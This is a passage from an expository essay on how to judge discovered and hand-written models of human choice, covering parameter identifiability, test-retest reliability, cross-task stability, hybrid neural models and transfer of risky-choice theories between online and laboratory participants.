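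For neural networks, restrictiveness is usually the practical measure, because it only requires training the network on invented behavior and checking how well it fits. Computing COMP exactly would require summing over all the datasets the network could fit, which is infeasible, and the approximation is unreliable for a model with so many weights. A small recurrent network can be retrained a hundred times quickly. Even a few runs would take a lot of compute for a model of Centaur's size, but they would be enough to show whether it can learn behavior that no human would produce.

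AIC and BIC are still reasonable for a quick first comparison of versions of one formula in a large sample. Cross-validation is the right tool when accurate prediction is the only goal.

### Why a short rule may still be false

A false rule can give the shortest description when data are scarce, as with the noisy equations of Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues. If a person's true probability of choosing B is 0.6 and they choose it 60 times out of 100, the fair coin describes the choices in 69.3 nats and the coin with a free bias in 69.9. With 600 choices of B out of 1,000, the description using the free bias is about 16 nats shorter.

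The shortest DataDIVER programs leave things out by design. A program from the lowest floor may lose up to half of the best program's improvement over the hand-written model, so the best program already describes the same behavior more accurately. The shorter program can be a good first description of how people learn, but what it omits isn't necessarily noise.

Simplifying a program can also change what it implies about the mind. In the programs for the task with four keys, the rule for the chosen option first looked like gradual learning, in which each reward moves an expectation part of the way toward that reward. Kasenberg and colleagues removed parts of the programs automatically and found that they could use a simpler rule, in which the latest reward overwrites the old value. This suggests that people remember the last result rather than learn slowly. The simpler rule is the better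 starting point, but its brevity isn't evidence that people's memory works this way. Kasenberg and colleagues treat their programs as candidate hypotheses that need further experiments.

The process behind a choice may not be short when written in Python, and a short rule for one experiment may not describe the causes of behavior. In the slot-machine example, "repeat the last choice" is about as simple as a rule can be and predicted nearly every choice, but it left out the payoffs that made the player switch.

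## Testing whether the parameters mean what their names say

Renaming the variable "learning rate" in a discovered program to "x7" would not change the program's predictions. The name matters only when researchers use it to describe people, for example when they conclude that someone with an estimate of 0.6 learns faster than someone with an estimate of 0.2. That conclusion can be wrong even if the program is short and predicts new choices well, because the choices may not determine the estimate, or the estimate may reflect attention or memory more than learning.

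### Settings that give the same predictions

A parameter is identifiable if no other setting of the program gives the same predictions. Suppose a program updates the value Q of the option a person has just chosen by

change in Q = α × (ρ × r − Q)

where r is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, α is the "learning rate" and ρ is the "reward sensitivity". Values start at 0, and a softmax with inverse temperature β turns them into choices.

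With α = 0.5, the model predicts the same choices for ρ = 1 and β = 4 as for ρ = 2 and β = 2. After one reward, Q is 0.5 under the first setting and 1 under the second, but β × Q is 2 under both. The softmax depends only on that product, so both settings give the rewarded option an 88 percent chance of being chosen over an untried one. They also agree on every later trial, because doubling ρ doubles every value and halving β cancels the change. No amount of choice data can therefore show whether a person cares a lot about rewards and chooses carelessly or cares little and chooses carefully. This is also a problem for anyone who wants to separate people's values from their errors.

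Some parameters are identifiable in principle but hard to tell apart in practice. With ρ set to 1, a learning rate of 0.5 with β = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1 with β = 10 both predict a 73 percent chance of repeating a choice after it is rewarded once. After two rewards, they predict 82 and 87 percent, so it takes many choices to separate them. A check that works for any program is to hold one parameter at several values and refit the others each time. If the likelihood stays flat, the data don't determine that parameter.

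The Cleaner in DisCo, the search system of Kwon and colleagues, flags two parameters as redundant if their correlation exceeds 0.9. It also flags any parameter that hardly varies between people. A language model then removes or merges the flagged parameters, and the simpler program replaces the original if its BIC is about as good.

Correlation between two parameters across people is an imperfect sign that they are redundant. In the example above, the optimizer can stop at any pair of ρ and β with the right product. That product differs from person to person, so the estimates need not correlate strongly. Two identifiable parameters can also correlate for a real reason. For example, fast learners may also choose more consistently.

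### Recovering known values and testing people twice

In a parameter recovery test, researchers simulate people with known parameter values, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the estimates with the true values. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues did this for two common tasks in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (2023). In the bandit task, people made 160 choices between pictures with stable chances of paying off. In the reversal task, they made 250 choices between two shapes, and the better shape changed from time to time. The researchers simulated 100 people per task, with two sessions each. They also had real people repeat the tasks after five weeks, 69 for the bandit task and 47 for the reversal task.

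The table shows correlations for a hand-written model with separate learning rates for gains and losses.

| Task | Parameter | True and recovered values | Two simulated sessions | Two real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Learning rate, gains | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Bandit | Learning rate, losses | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Bandit | Inverse temperature | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Reversal | Learning rate, gains | 0.74 | 0.59 | about 0 |
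| Reversal | Learning rate, losses | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Reversal | Inverse temperature | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The simulated people kept the same values in both sessions, so the fourth column shows how well the estimates would agree if real people's values were also stable. Most of the real correlations are far lower, so estimation error explains only part of the instability. The same participants' scores on a short personality questionnaire correlated between 0.68 and 0.93 across the five weeks. Even a simple measure, how often participants repeated a choice after a win, was more stable than the learning rate for gains. Its correlations were 0.53 and 0.63 in the two tasks.

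These estimates come from a hierarchical method, which uses the whole group's data to make each person's estimate more stable. With ordinary maximum likelihood, which DisCo uses, the retest correlations for the bandit learning rates were 0.11 and 0.16.

The best-fitting model can also have a parameter that is recovered poorly. Schaaf and colleagues added a parameter for how strongly people revise the value of the option they did not choose. The model with this parameter fit best in several of their comparisons, but in the reversal task the parameter's recovered values correlated at most 0.08 with the true ones. Kwon and colleagues don't report a recovery test for DisCo's parameters. In their reversal task, they estimate each person's parameters from only 45 choices.

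Other studies have found poor to moderate stability. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, which used a four-option task, reports learning-rate reliabilities of 0.60 for rewards and 0.63 for punishments. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* reports 0.23 for wins and 0.53 for losses.

Low reliability makes a parameter a poor measure of a person, but it isn't evidence that the process it represents doesn't exist. If everyone had a learning rate of exactly 0.3, the rule would still describe how people learn, but estimates from two sessions would be uncorrelated because all the differences between people's estimates would be noise.

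### The same person in different tasks

If a learning rate is a trait, it should also carry over from one task to another. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks in one session. Participants learned which flower each butterfly prefers, looked for a coin that switched between two boxes at unpredictable times, and learned which button goes with each picture.

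The average learning rate for good outcomes was 0.22 with the butterflies, 0.77 with the boxes and 0.07 with the buttons. All the parameters differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. How a person compared with others in one task only weakly predicted how they compared in another. After the researchers controlled for age, the learning rate in the butterfly task predicted the rates in the other two (with coefficients of 0.13 and 0.23), but the rates in the box and button tasks didn't predict each other.

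The learning rate for bad outcomes even followed a different age pattern in each task. In the box task it was lowest at about age 13 to 15, while in the button task it rose into early adulthood. The likely reason is that a bad outcome is weaker evidence of a wrong choice in the box task. The correct box is empty a quarter of the time, so a good learner should react little to an empty one. In the button task, feedback is always accurate, so a good learner should react strongly to a bad outcome.

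Eckstein and colleagues also simulated people who had the same parameter values in all three tasks. The fitted values then agreed across tasks, so the fitting method could have detected a trait if there had been one. They conclude that "we cannot measure an individual's 'intrinsic learning rate'". The link between learning rate and behavior did carry over. In both the butterfly and box tasks, people with a higher learning rate for good outcomes more often repeated a choice that had just earned a reward. A learning rate is therefore a fair summary of how someone responded to rewards in one task.

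Discovered coefficients can shift between tasks too. LaFollette and colleagues' equation for expectations uses the same coefficients for everyone, so it doesn't describe individual differences. When new participants did a version of the phone task in which the true rate of working phones drifted four times as fast, the search produced an equation of the same form, but the coefficient of Q² changed from −0.24 to −0.17. With that change, expectations under constant good news settle at 0.77 instead of 0.68.

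### Links with age, IQ and questionnaires

A parameter's name is better supported if its estimates correlate with an independent measure of what the name describes. Kwon and colleagues correlated the parameters of DisCo's programs with age, an IQ estimate and symptom questionnaires. Their clearest result comes from the two-step task and concerns w, the weight a person gives to planning ahead rather than repeating rewarded choices. The table shows the runs that started from the hybrid model and used the Cleaner, with and without the Validator, DisCo's check for invalid programs.

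| Validator | BIC | w and age | w and IQ | β and IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 224.9 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| On (three runs) | 221.8 | −0.22 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| On | 216.2 | −0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Off (two runs) | 221.8 | −0.22 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Off | 218.8 | −0.14 | 0.15 | not significant |
| Off | 173.3 | not significant | not significant | −0.13 |
| Off | 139.7 | −0.15 | 0.12 | not significant |

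Age accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in w (r = −0.23), and IQ accounts for about 1.4 percent (r = 0.12). Both correlations are in the direction that earlier studies found, which is some support for calling w a planning weight, but they are far too weak to support conclusions about an individual.

The agreement between runs is also limited evidence, because all the runs used the same participants and the three with identical scores probably found the same program. The weight w was already in the hand-written model from which the search started, so its links with age and IQ support a parameter that the search kept rather than discovered.

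Kwon and colleagues argue that the links become less consistent without the Validator. This is clearest in the two runs with suspiciously good scores. In the run that scored 173.3, the links with w disappeared and the link between β and IQ changed sign. A researcher who picked that program for its score would have concluded that people with higher IQs choose more randomly. But the links between w and both age and IQ still appeared in nine of the ten hybrid runs without the Validator, counting those that also lacked the Cleaner.

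Unreliable estimates are one reason why such correlations are small. Zorowitz and Niv point out that a measure's reliability limits how strongly it can correlate with anything else. By the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If a learning rate has a reliability of 0.22 and a questionnaire has one of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.3 between them will appear as 0.13. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would then take about 460 people, instead of the 85 needed if both measures were perfectly reliable.

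Carelessness can have the opposite effect and create links that aren't real. DisCo's reversal data come from Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*. They added questions with impossible or very unlikely answers to the symptom questionnaires, and 85 of the 386 participants (22 percent) gave such an answer at least once. Most people report few symptoms, so someone who answers at random appears to have many. On the mania scale, careless participants averaged 10.2 and attentive ones 3.9. If careless people also press keys at random in the task, their β will be low, and β will seem to fall as symptoms rise. In a simulation with 15 percent careless people, carelessness alone produced a correlation of −0.31 between symptoms and task accuracy.

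Larger samples make the problem worse because they make a spurious correlation easier to detect. Excluding people who failed the questionnaire checks removed more of the spurious correlation than excluding those who did badly on the task. *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health* (Sarna, Dar and Mazor, 2026) reports a similar problem in studies that link psychiatric traits to people's confidence in their own answers.

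Kwon and colleagues used all 386 participants. With both safeguards on, they found only one significant link in the reversal task, a correlation of −0.16 between β and a scale of behavioral inhibition. Careless participants probably didn't produce this correlation by scoring higher on the scale, since their average was nearly the same as that of attentive participants. But the program in that run scored 76.06, the same as the hand-written model, so the search had probably returned its starting point. The program with the forgetting parameter had no significant links.

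### Moving one parameter at a time

A stronger test than correlation is to change something in the experiment that should affect only one parameter, because correlations can't show what a parameter responds to. Telling people that payoffs will change more often should raise the learning rate but not β, while time pressure should lower β. If the learning rate also falls under time pressure, the name "learning rate" is too narrow for what the parameter measures.

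Practice can change many parameters at once. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* describes a task in which people must act or hold back to win or avoid losing. Between the first session and one three days later, sensitivity to rewards and punishments nearly tripled, the learning rate for rewards fell, and the biases toward acting and holding back both changed. Without a control group, researchers who measured patients before and after treatment could mistake such changes for an effect of the treatment on learning.

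One way to test a forgetting parameter is to show the last result from each option on the screen. The parameter should fall toward zero if it measures forgetting, but stay about the same if it reflects a habit of repeating choices.

### Forgetting or unequal learning rates

In the reversal task that Kwon and colleagues used, people choose among three options. One gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the others 20 percent, and the best option changes every 15 trials. The hand-written model has separate learning rates for good and bad news, so under this model some people are slow to leave an option that is no longer the best because bad news affects them less. The best program DisCo found from that starting point has one learning rate, and the values of unchosen options decay. Under this program, some people are slow to switch because they have forgotten that the alternatives were any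 good.

The two accounts can make the same prediction. Suppose option A has a value of 0.8 and B has 0.4, and someone picks A and gets nothing. If their learning rate for bad news is 0.2, A's value falls to 0.64 and B's stays at 0.4. If they instead have a learning rate of 0.4 and forget 40 percent of each unchosen value per trial, A's value falls to 0.48 and B's to 0.24. A's value is 0.24 higher than B's either way, so with β = 5, both accounts predict that the person will choose A over B 77 percent of the time.

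The BIC scores are inconclusive about forgetting. The forgetting program scored 70.3 and the hand-written model 76.1 (lower is better). But when DisCo started from an empty model, it found a program with a single learning rate and no forgetting, which scored 70.6. Forgetting improves the predictions by about 4 points of misfit, but BIC's penalty for the extra parameter cancels almost all of that. The case for forgetting is stronger if one ignores the penalty, which is reasonable when scoring held-out choices.

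Kwon and colleagues predict that people return more slowly to options they have not chosen for a long time. In ordinary data, this pattern would not distinguish the accounts. People avoid the options they think are worst, so those options go unchosen for longest and people are slow to return to them, even if they forget nothing. The experimenter therefore has to control the delay.

One way is to let people learn about A and B, then offer only C for five trials, and then offer A against B:

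| Account | Value of A after the delay | Value of B after the delay | Chance of choosing A (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning rates | 0.80 | 0.40 | 88% |
| Forgetting 40% per trial | 0.06 | 0.03 | 54% |

A habit of repeating the last choice can't affect the result, because C is no longer available. To test directly for separate learning rates, the experimenter can ask people to state their expectations, as in the phone task, and compare how much these change after good and bad surprises of the same size. People might both repeat their choices and learn at different rates from good and bad surprises.

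A third account is that people revise the value of the unchosen option as if it had produced the opposite result. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* notes that the best-fitting models in several studies of two-option reversal learning do this. It makes sense when only one option can be good at a time. Like forgetting, it would shrink the difference between A and B during the delay. To distinguish the two, the experimenter could make C fail on all five trials and then offer a choice between A and a coin flip for the same reward. Under DisCo's program, A would be worth almost nothing by then, so people should take the coin flip. If they instead treat C's failures as evidence that A is good, they should choose A.

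### Replacing parts of a model with networks

All these tests assume that the model has the right parts. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*. They collected 617,871 choices from 862 people in a four-key task like the one Kasenberg and colleagues analyzed. They started from the best hand-written model they could find and replaced its equations with small neural networks, which can learn any function of their inputs. Then they gave the networks more inputs, one kind at a time.

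| Model | What determines the new value of the chosen option | Choices predicted in new people |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | A linear rule using the reward and the old value | 60.6% |
| Free update | Any function of the reward and the old value | 60.8% |
| Context | The same, plus the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory | The reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | Anything in the history | 68.3% |

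The free-update model can represent any equation with those two inputs, yet it predicted no better than the hand-written model, which counts against all such equations. The memory model is sufficient in the sense that it predicts as well as the unrestricted network, even with restrictions such as processing rewards and past choices separately and having the values of unchosen options decay at a constant rate. Removing these restrictions did not improve its predictions.

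The results cast doubt on the idea of a learning rate. The memory model, which predicts much better than the free-update network, doesn't use the old value at all. Like the simplified programs of Kasenberg and colleagues, it turns the latest reward directly into a new value, and its memory of earlier rewards determines how strongly the value depends on the size of the reward. Eckstein and colleagues found that the free-update network, by contrast, had learned nearly the same linear rule as the hand-written model. A researcher who had inspected only that network would have taken this as confirmation that people move their expectations part of the way toward each reward.

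People also stayed with a key more often after its reward rose to a given level than after it fell to that level, a pattern that no ordinary learning rate can produce. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, the hand-written model values a key at 52.5 if it gives 40 points and then 60, but at 62.5 if it gives 80 and then 60. The model therefore predicts that people will stay more often after the fall. This holds for any learning rate between 0 and 1, because a higher earlier reward always raises the average. The memory model reproduced people's pattern when it generated its own choices.

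One can still fit a learning rate to these people, but no step in the better model corresponds to it. Learning is still gradual, because the memory changes a little with each reward. Some parts of the memory follow the last few rewards and others follow the whole history, so the model learns at several speeds how rewarding the task has been overall.

The memory has some support from data the model was not trained on. Its largest component, which tracks how sensitive a person currently is to the size of rewards, also predicted that person's response times.

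The study provides less evidence about differences between people. Eckstein and colleagues fit one model to everyone, so they don't offer a better personal measure to replace the learning rate. They acknowledge that flexible networks can pick up differences between people from the choice history, which may account for part of the advantage, though their additional analyses suggest it isn't the main reason. The best architecture may also depend on the task. In *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning*, the context model predicted reversal learning best.

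### When the words and the code disagree

A discovered program often comes with comments and variable names that a language model wrote. Readers tend to rely on these, but only the code affects the predictions. The best DisCo programs contain several mismatches:

| Task and starting model | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step, model-free | "Decay factor" | Multiplies values by the parameter, so a higher number means less decay |
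| Two-step, hybrid | "Decay factor" | Multiplies values by 1 minus the parameter, so a higher number means more decay |
| Two-step, empty | An update based on "transition probabilities" | Contains no transition probabilities |
| Reversal, hand-written | "Risk-Sensitive" learning | Uses one learning rate for good and bad news |
| Word memory, empty | "Bias" | Sets how well the person tells old words from new ones |

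In three hybrid runs with identical scores, the parameter γ correlated with obsessive-compulsive symptoms at −0.12, +0.12 and −0.12. The sign probably differs because of the two meanings of "decay factor". If γ is the share of a value that people keep in some of these programs and the share they lose in others, the runs agree, but someone who compared only the names would see a contradiction.

A verbal summary can also leave out an important consequence. In the standard model of word recognition, d′ measures how well a person tells old words from new ones, and the criterion c sets how strong a memory must be before they say "yes". A negative c describes someone who leans toward yes. DisCo's program passes c through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1. Kwon and colleagues describe this as limiting the criterion's influence at extreme values, but it also prevents the program from representing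 anyone with a negative c. With d′ = 1 and c = −0.5, the standard model predicts that a person says yes to 84 percent of old words and 50 percent of new ones. At the same d′, the program's predictions can't exceed 69 and 31 percent.

To catch misnamed parameters, one person can write down what the verbal description implies should happen when each parameter increases, and another can increase it in the code and compare the results. This takes minutes for a program with three parameters. The check would have shown that "forgetting" in the reversal program makes an option look as if it never gives a reward, whereas people who forget might only be unsure whether it does.

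### Hand-written models fail these tests too

These standards may seem unfair to discovered models, since most of the failures above come from models that psychologists wrote by hand, including those whose learning rates changed over five weeks and across the three tasks. Psychologists had interpreted such parameters for years before anyone tested them this way.

The objection is right that unstable parameters are a reason to prefer an old model to a discovered one only if the old model's parameters are more stable in the same people. But this doesn't make the discovered parameters any more meaningful. When a language model calls a variable "learning rate", the name comes from research in which its meaning was already in doubt.

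Discovered models carry an extra risk because a search works with existing data, and the experiment may never have varied what a new parameter is supposed to measure. Researchers who write a model by hand often design the experiment to measure its parameters, as with the two-step task and the planning weight. But a search can automatically reject programs whose parameters can't be recovered, whereas a researcher with a favorite model may never test for recovery.

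## Testing the rule on other people, problems and tasks

The tests so far mostly use data from the experiment that produced the rule. A rule that explains behavior should also work for other people and in other situations, at least where the same causes operate. How much a successful test shows depends on how the test data differ from the data used to fit the rule.

### Four distances

| What changes | Example with the product task | What success rules out | What could still be wrong |
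|---|---|---|---|
| The people | New participants answer the same problems | The rule fits the quirks of a few individuals | The model may only store the usual answer to each problem |
| The problems | Similar participants see new combinations of ratings | The model only stores answers | The model may only fill gaps between problems it was fitted to |
| The subject pool or platform | Students in a laboratory replace workers online | The rule depends on one group's pay, attention or background | The rule may depend on how the task asks the question |
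| The task | People name a price for each product instead of choosing one | The rule depends on one way of asking | The rule may be right for the wrong reason |

Suppose 1,000 people have answered every product problem. A table of the share who chose B in each problem will predict the choices of new participants from the same pool about as well as any model that ignores individual differences. But the table contains no rule and cannot predict choices in a new problem. Centaur's main score comes from this kind of test, since its held-out participants took part in experiments that the training data also covered.

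A test on new problems rules out such a table, but what else it shows depends on which problems the researcher holds out. If the researcher holds out a random tenth of 10,000 problems, nearly all of them will closely resemble problems in the training data, and a model can do well by averaging what people did on those. Holding out a whole region, such as every gamble with a prize above $50, tests whether the rule works outside the range of the training data.

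Testing a rule on a new task requires an extra assumption. To predict prices from a rule about choices, a researcher has to assume how the products' scores turn into prices. If the prediction fails, that assumption may be wrong rather than the rule.

### A theory found in nearly 10,000 gambles

Risky choice is a good test case because researchers have applied the same kind of model to different people, problems and platforms. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset.

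Many theories of risky choice give each gamble a value of the form

value = Σ u(xᵢ) × π(pᵢ)

where xᵢ is a possible payoff, pᵢ is its probability, u is how much a person values money, and π is how much weight they give a probability. Expected value leaves both numbers as they are. Expected utility allows u to be a curve, and prospect theory allows π to be one too. Researchers usually pick a formula for each curve. Peterson and colleagues instead had small neural networks learn the curves from the choices, while the rest of the equation stayed fixed.

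Peterson and colleagues then removed the remaining assumptions one at a time. In one class of models, a gamble's value can be any function of its own payoffs and probabilities, but it can't depend on the other gamble. In the most general class, the predicted choice can be any function of both gambles. Each class contains the simpler ones, so if a more general class predicts held-out problems better, the assumption they removed was probably wrong. They trained the models on about 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others.

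| Model | Problems where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve for money | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with both curves learned | 82.3% |
| Any function of both gambles | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |

The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. None of 21 other published theories beat prospect theory on these data. But hand-written models tended to predict better than the networks when there was only as much data as in earlier experiments.

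The general network predicts best but offers little insight, so Peterson and colleagues looked for a simpler model with the same strengths. Their mixture of theories has two curves for money and two for probabilities. Two neural networks take both gambles as input and set how much weight each curve gets. One learned curve for money treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One curve for probabilities is a straight line, and the other overweights small probabilities.

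For example, a gamble with even chances of winning $20 and losing $15 is worth $2.50 if gains and losses count equally, and −$5 if losses count double. A mixture of those two curves gives the gamble a positive value only if the first curve gets more than two thirds of the weight. Because the weights depend on both gambles being compared, changing the alternative can change how much the same loss matters.

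When one gamble stochastically dominates the other, the model doesn't use the curves and always predicts the same learned percentage. Gamble A stochastically dominates gamble B if A gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts.

The mixture needs less data than the general network and predicts almost as well. After Peterson and colleagues adjusted it to individual participants, its mean squared error on those participants' other choices was 0.058, against 0.063 for prospect theory. Its curves are easy to read, but the networks that choose between them are hard to interpret. Peterson and colleagues found that the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predict which curve for money applies. This summary is useful, but it isn't a written rule that someone could apply to a new problem.

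### From online workers to laboratory students

Peterson and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They reproduced their main findings with 1,000 problems and new participants from Prolific, another online platform. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) asked whether networks trained on the Mechanical Turk data would also predict choices made in a laboratory.

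Thomas and colleagues used two laboratory datasets from the 2015 and 2018 public prediction contests, in which the participants making the choices were students at the Technion and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The online experiment had copied the contests' format, so a model fitted to one dataset could be used to predict choices in the others. They also tested BEAST, a hand-written theory in which people compare the expected values and a few imagined outcomes of each gamble. Some of these outcomes are pessimistic, and others are drawn as if all payoffs were equally likely.

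The table shows the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, in predicting what share of people choose a gamble in held-out problems.

| Model | Fitted to | Laboratory, 2015 | Laboratory, 2018 | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory, 2015 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 15.9 |
| Random forest | Laboratory, 2015 | 10.5 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| Neural network | Laboratory, 2015 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 16.6 |
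| The same network with added noise | Laboratory, 2015 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| Neural network | Online | 13.9 | 15.4 | 11.4 |
| Neural network trained on BEAST first | Online | 11.7 | 12.5 | 10.0 |

(A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The neural network fitted to the laboratory data also trained on BEAST's predictions first.)

The laboratory network predicted new students' choices on new problems almost as well as it had predicted the 2015 test problems. Its error doubled only when the platform changed. BEAST has only a handful of parameters, but its error also rose sharply online, so overfitting by flexible networks can't be the whole explanation. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the two groups behaved differently.

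The difference was largest in problems where one gamble was clearly better. Suppose gamble A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5, 5 and 90 percent, and gamble B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10, 5 and 85 percent. A dominates B, though that takes a moment to see. In 95 percent of problems with a dominating gamble, between 84 and 100 percent of laboratory participants chose it, compared with 62 to 97 percent of online participants.

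Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online choices were noisier. They took the laboratory network's predictions and assumed that some online participants guess, while the rest have the same preferences as the students but choose less consistently:

online share = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × (laboratory share with its log-odds multiplied by 0.62)

This formula predicts that 76 percent of online participants will choose a gamble that 95 percent of students choose, and that 55 percent will choose one that 60 percent of students choose. The formula reduced the laboratory network's error on the online data from 16.6 to 12.4 points.

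Thomas and colleagues estimated this correction's two numbers from the online data, so it is not pure transfer. The correction also doesn't show why the online choices were noisier. The students made 750 choices each for an average payment of 45 shekels, while online participants made 200 choices each for 75 cents plus a bonus. The groups also lived in different countries. Inattention may also have contributed, although Thomas and colleagues cite research in which online workers did better than laboratory participants on an attention check.

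### What remains of the discovered theory

Thomas and colleagues argue that the 2021 study is difficult to see as the automatic discovery of a general theory of risky choice. This criticism is fair for the unconstrained networks, which learned the online participants' noise along with their preferences. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) had earlier raised a related doubt, describing a "paradox of excess predictability" in which the best predictive models have nearly 50 percent less squared error than the standard modern version of prospect theory. This gap may be partly because a network can learn how noisy a particular dataset is.

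The conclusion is less certain for the mixture of theories, which Thomas and colleagues did not test. They also included problems with unknown probabilities, which Peterson and colleagues had excluded. The mixture's fixed percentage for dominated gambles would almost certainly transfer badly, because a percentage learned from online workers would be too low for the students.

Other parts may transfer better. The noise formula moves every prediction toward 50 percent but never past it, so the gamble the laboratory network favors remains the favorite. Insofar as the formula works, the two groups tend to agree about which gamble is better but differ in how reliably they choose it. The claim that people's valuation of a gamble depends on the alternative could then be true of both groups. Testing this would require fitting the mixture to the online data, re-estimating only the noise and the fixed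 percentage on the laboratory data, and comparing the result with prospect theory fitted the same way.

Four of the five people who wrote the 2021 paper also worked on a method that starts from a hand-written theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the 2018 contest, in which teams predicted choices on 60 problems that the organizers kept secret until entries closed. The winning entry used a machine-learning algorithm whose inputs included BEAST's predictions and features describing the psychological tendencies behind BEAST.

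The contest report converts each model's error into an equivalent number of people. A score of 20 means that the model predicts the next person's choice about as well as the average choice of 20 other people does. The winner scored 23.7. The best entry without machine learning, based heavily on BEAST, scored 22.7, and the difference was not significant. The only entry that used no behavioral theory scored 15.2 and came 16th out of 20.

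With 210 problems to learn from, machine learning added little to a good theory. The winning combined model's predictions correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's, so Plonsky and colleagues argue that BEAST's mechanisms can explain most of what it predicts. The mechanisms can't explain the cases where the two models disagree, but those cases show where the theory needs work.

In the final version of that paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) call the winning model BEAST-GB and test it on two large datasets. It predicted choices better than dozens of behavioral models and better than neural networks trained on extensive data. In experimental settings it had not seen, it also predicted choices better than "direct empirical generalization", which uses people's observed choices in one setting to predict choices in another. This is the strongest evidence so far that a partly black-box model can transfer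 to new settings, although much of what transferred came from a theory.

A theory can also help before training. *Combining theory and data to predict and explain human decisions* (Griffiths, 2024), a talk by a co-author of the 2021 paper, lists three ways to combine theories with machine learning: training a model on a theory's predictions first, constraining the model with the theory, and using an unconstrained model to find faults in the theory. Thomas and colleagues' results support the first. Training the online network on BEAST's predictions first lowered its error on the 2015 laboratory problems from 13.9 points to 11.7.

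### Measuring transfer error

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, argues that a model that predicts imperfectly in many settings can be worth more than one that predicts very accurately in a single setting, because people can apply what they learn in one place to decisions in another. Comparing models in this way requires a measure of how well they transfer. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, define three:

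transfer error = error on a new dataset, using parameters fitted elsewhere

normalized transfer error = transfer error / lowest error that any of the compared models achieves when fitted to the new dataset

transfer deterioration = transfer error / the same model's error when fitted to the new dataset

Normalizing matters because some datasets are harder to predict than others. In the results of Thomas and colleagues, the laboratory network has an error of 16.6 points online, while the online network that trained on BEAST first has an error of only 11.7 in the 2015 laboratory data. Online data may therefore seem the better basis for a general model. But the lowest error in the table is 10.0 points for the online data and 7.3 for the 2015 laboratory data. Dividing by these gives about 1.7 and 1.6, so transfer is about equally poor in both directions. (Andrews and colleagues would divide by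 the error on the data used for fitting, which is usually a little lower.)

Transfer deterioration measures how much a model would gain from refitting. A model that predicts everything equally badly has low deterioration, so this measure alone can't identify the best model.

Andrews and colleagues applied the measures to certainty equivalents from 44 subject pools in 14 papers. One of these papers contributed 30 pools, each from a different country. The researchers compared expected utility and prospect theory with two black boxes, a random forest and a kernel regression. The kernel regression predicts a new answer from the answers to similar lotteries.

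In 38 of the 44 pools, each black box predicted held-out answers from the same pool better than both economic models did, though not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

To measure transfer, the researchers fitted each model to one pool and tested it on another, for all 44 × 43 = 1,892 ordered pairs. The middle 90 percent of the results gives a forecast interval for a new pool. Its guaranteed coverage is lower than 90 percent, because a new pool may differ from the 44 that the researchers observed:

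coverage ≥ 2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1 ≈ 0.81

The 81 percent forecast interval for normalized transfer error was 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both models sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the forest's worst errors were much larger. The intervals' guaranteed coverage assumes that the new pool comes from the same population of studies as the others. Prospect theory still had smaller worst-case errors under several weaker versions of this assumption.

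### Why the random forest failed

The forest's poor transfer does not seem to come from having learned peculiarities of one group of people. If it did, the forest should also have transferred badly between the 30 countries, where participants valued almost exactly the same 27 lotteries. In those data, the forecast intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across the models, both theories and black boxes, though small differences remained in the other two measures.

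The forest's disadvantage appears when the lotteries change. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a person who values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility fits this answer if the value of an amount x is about x^0.58. A decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for every lottery. Both models will wrongly predict $3 for someone who values the same lottery at $4.

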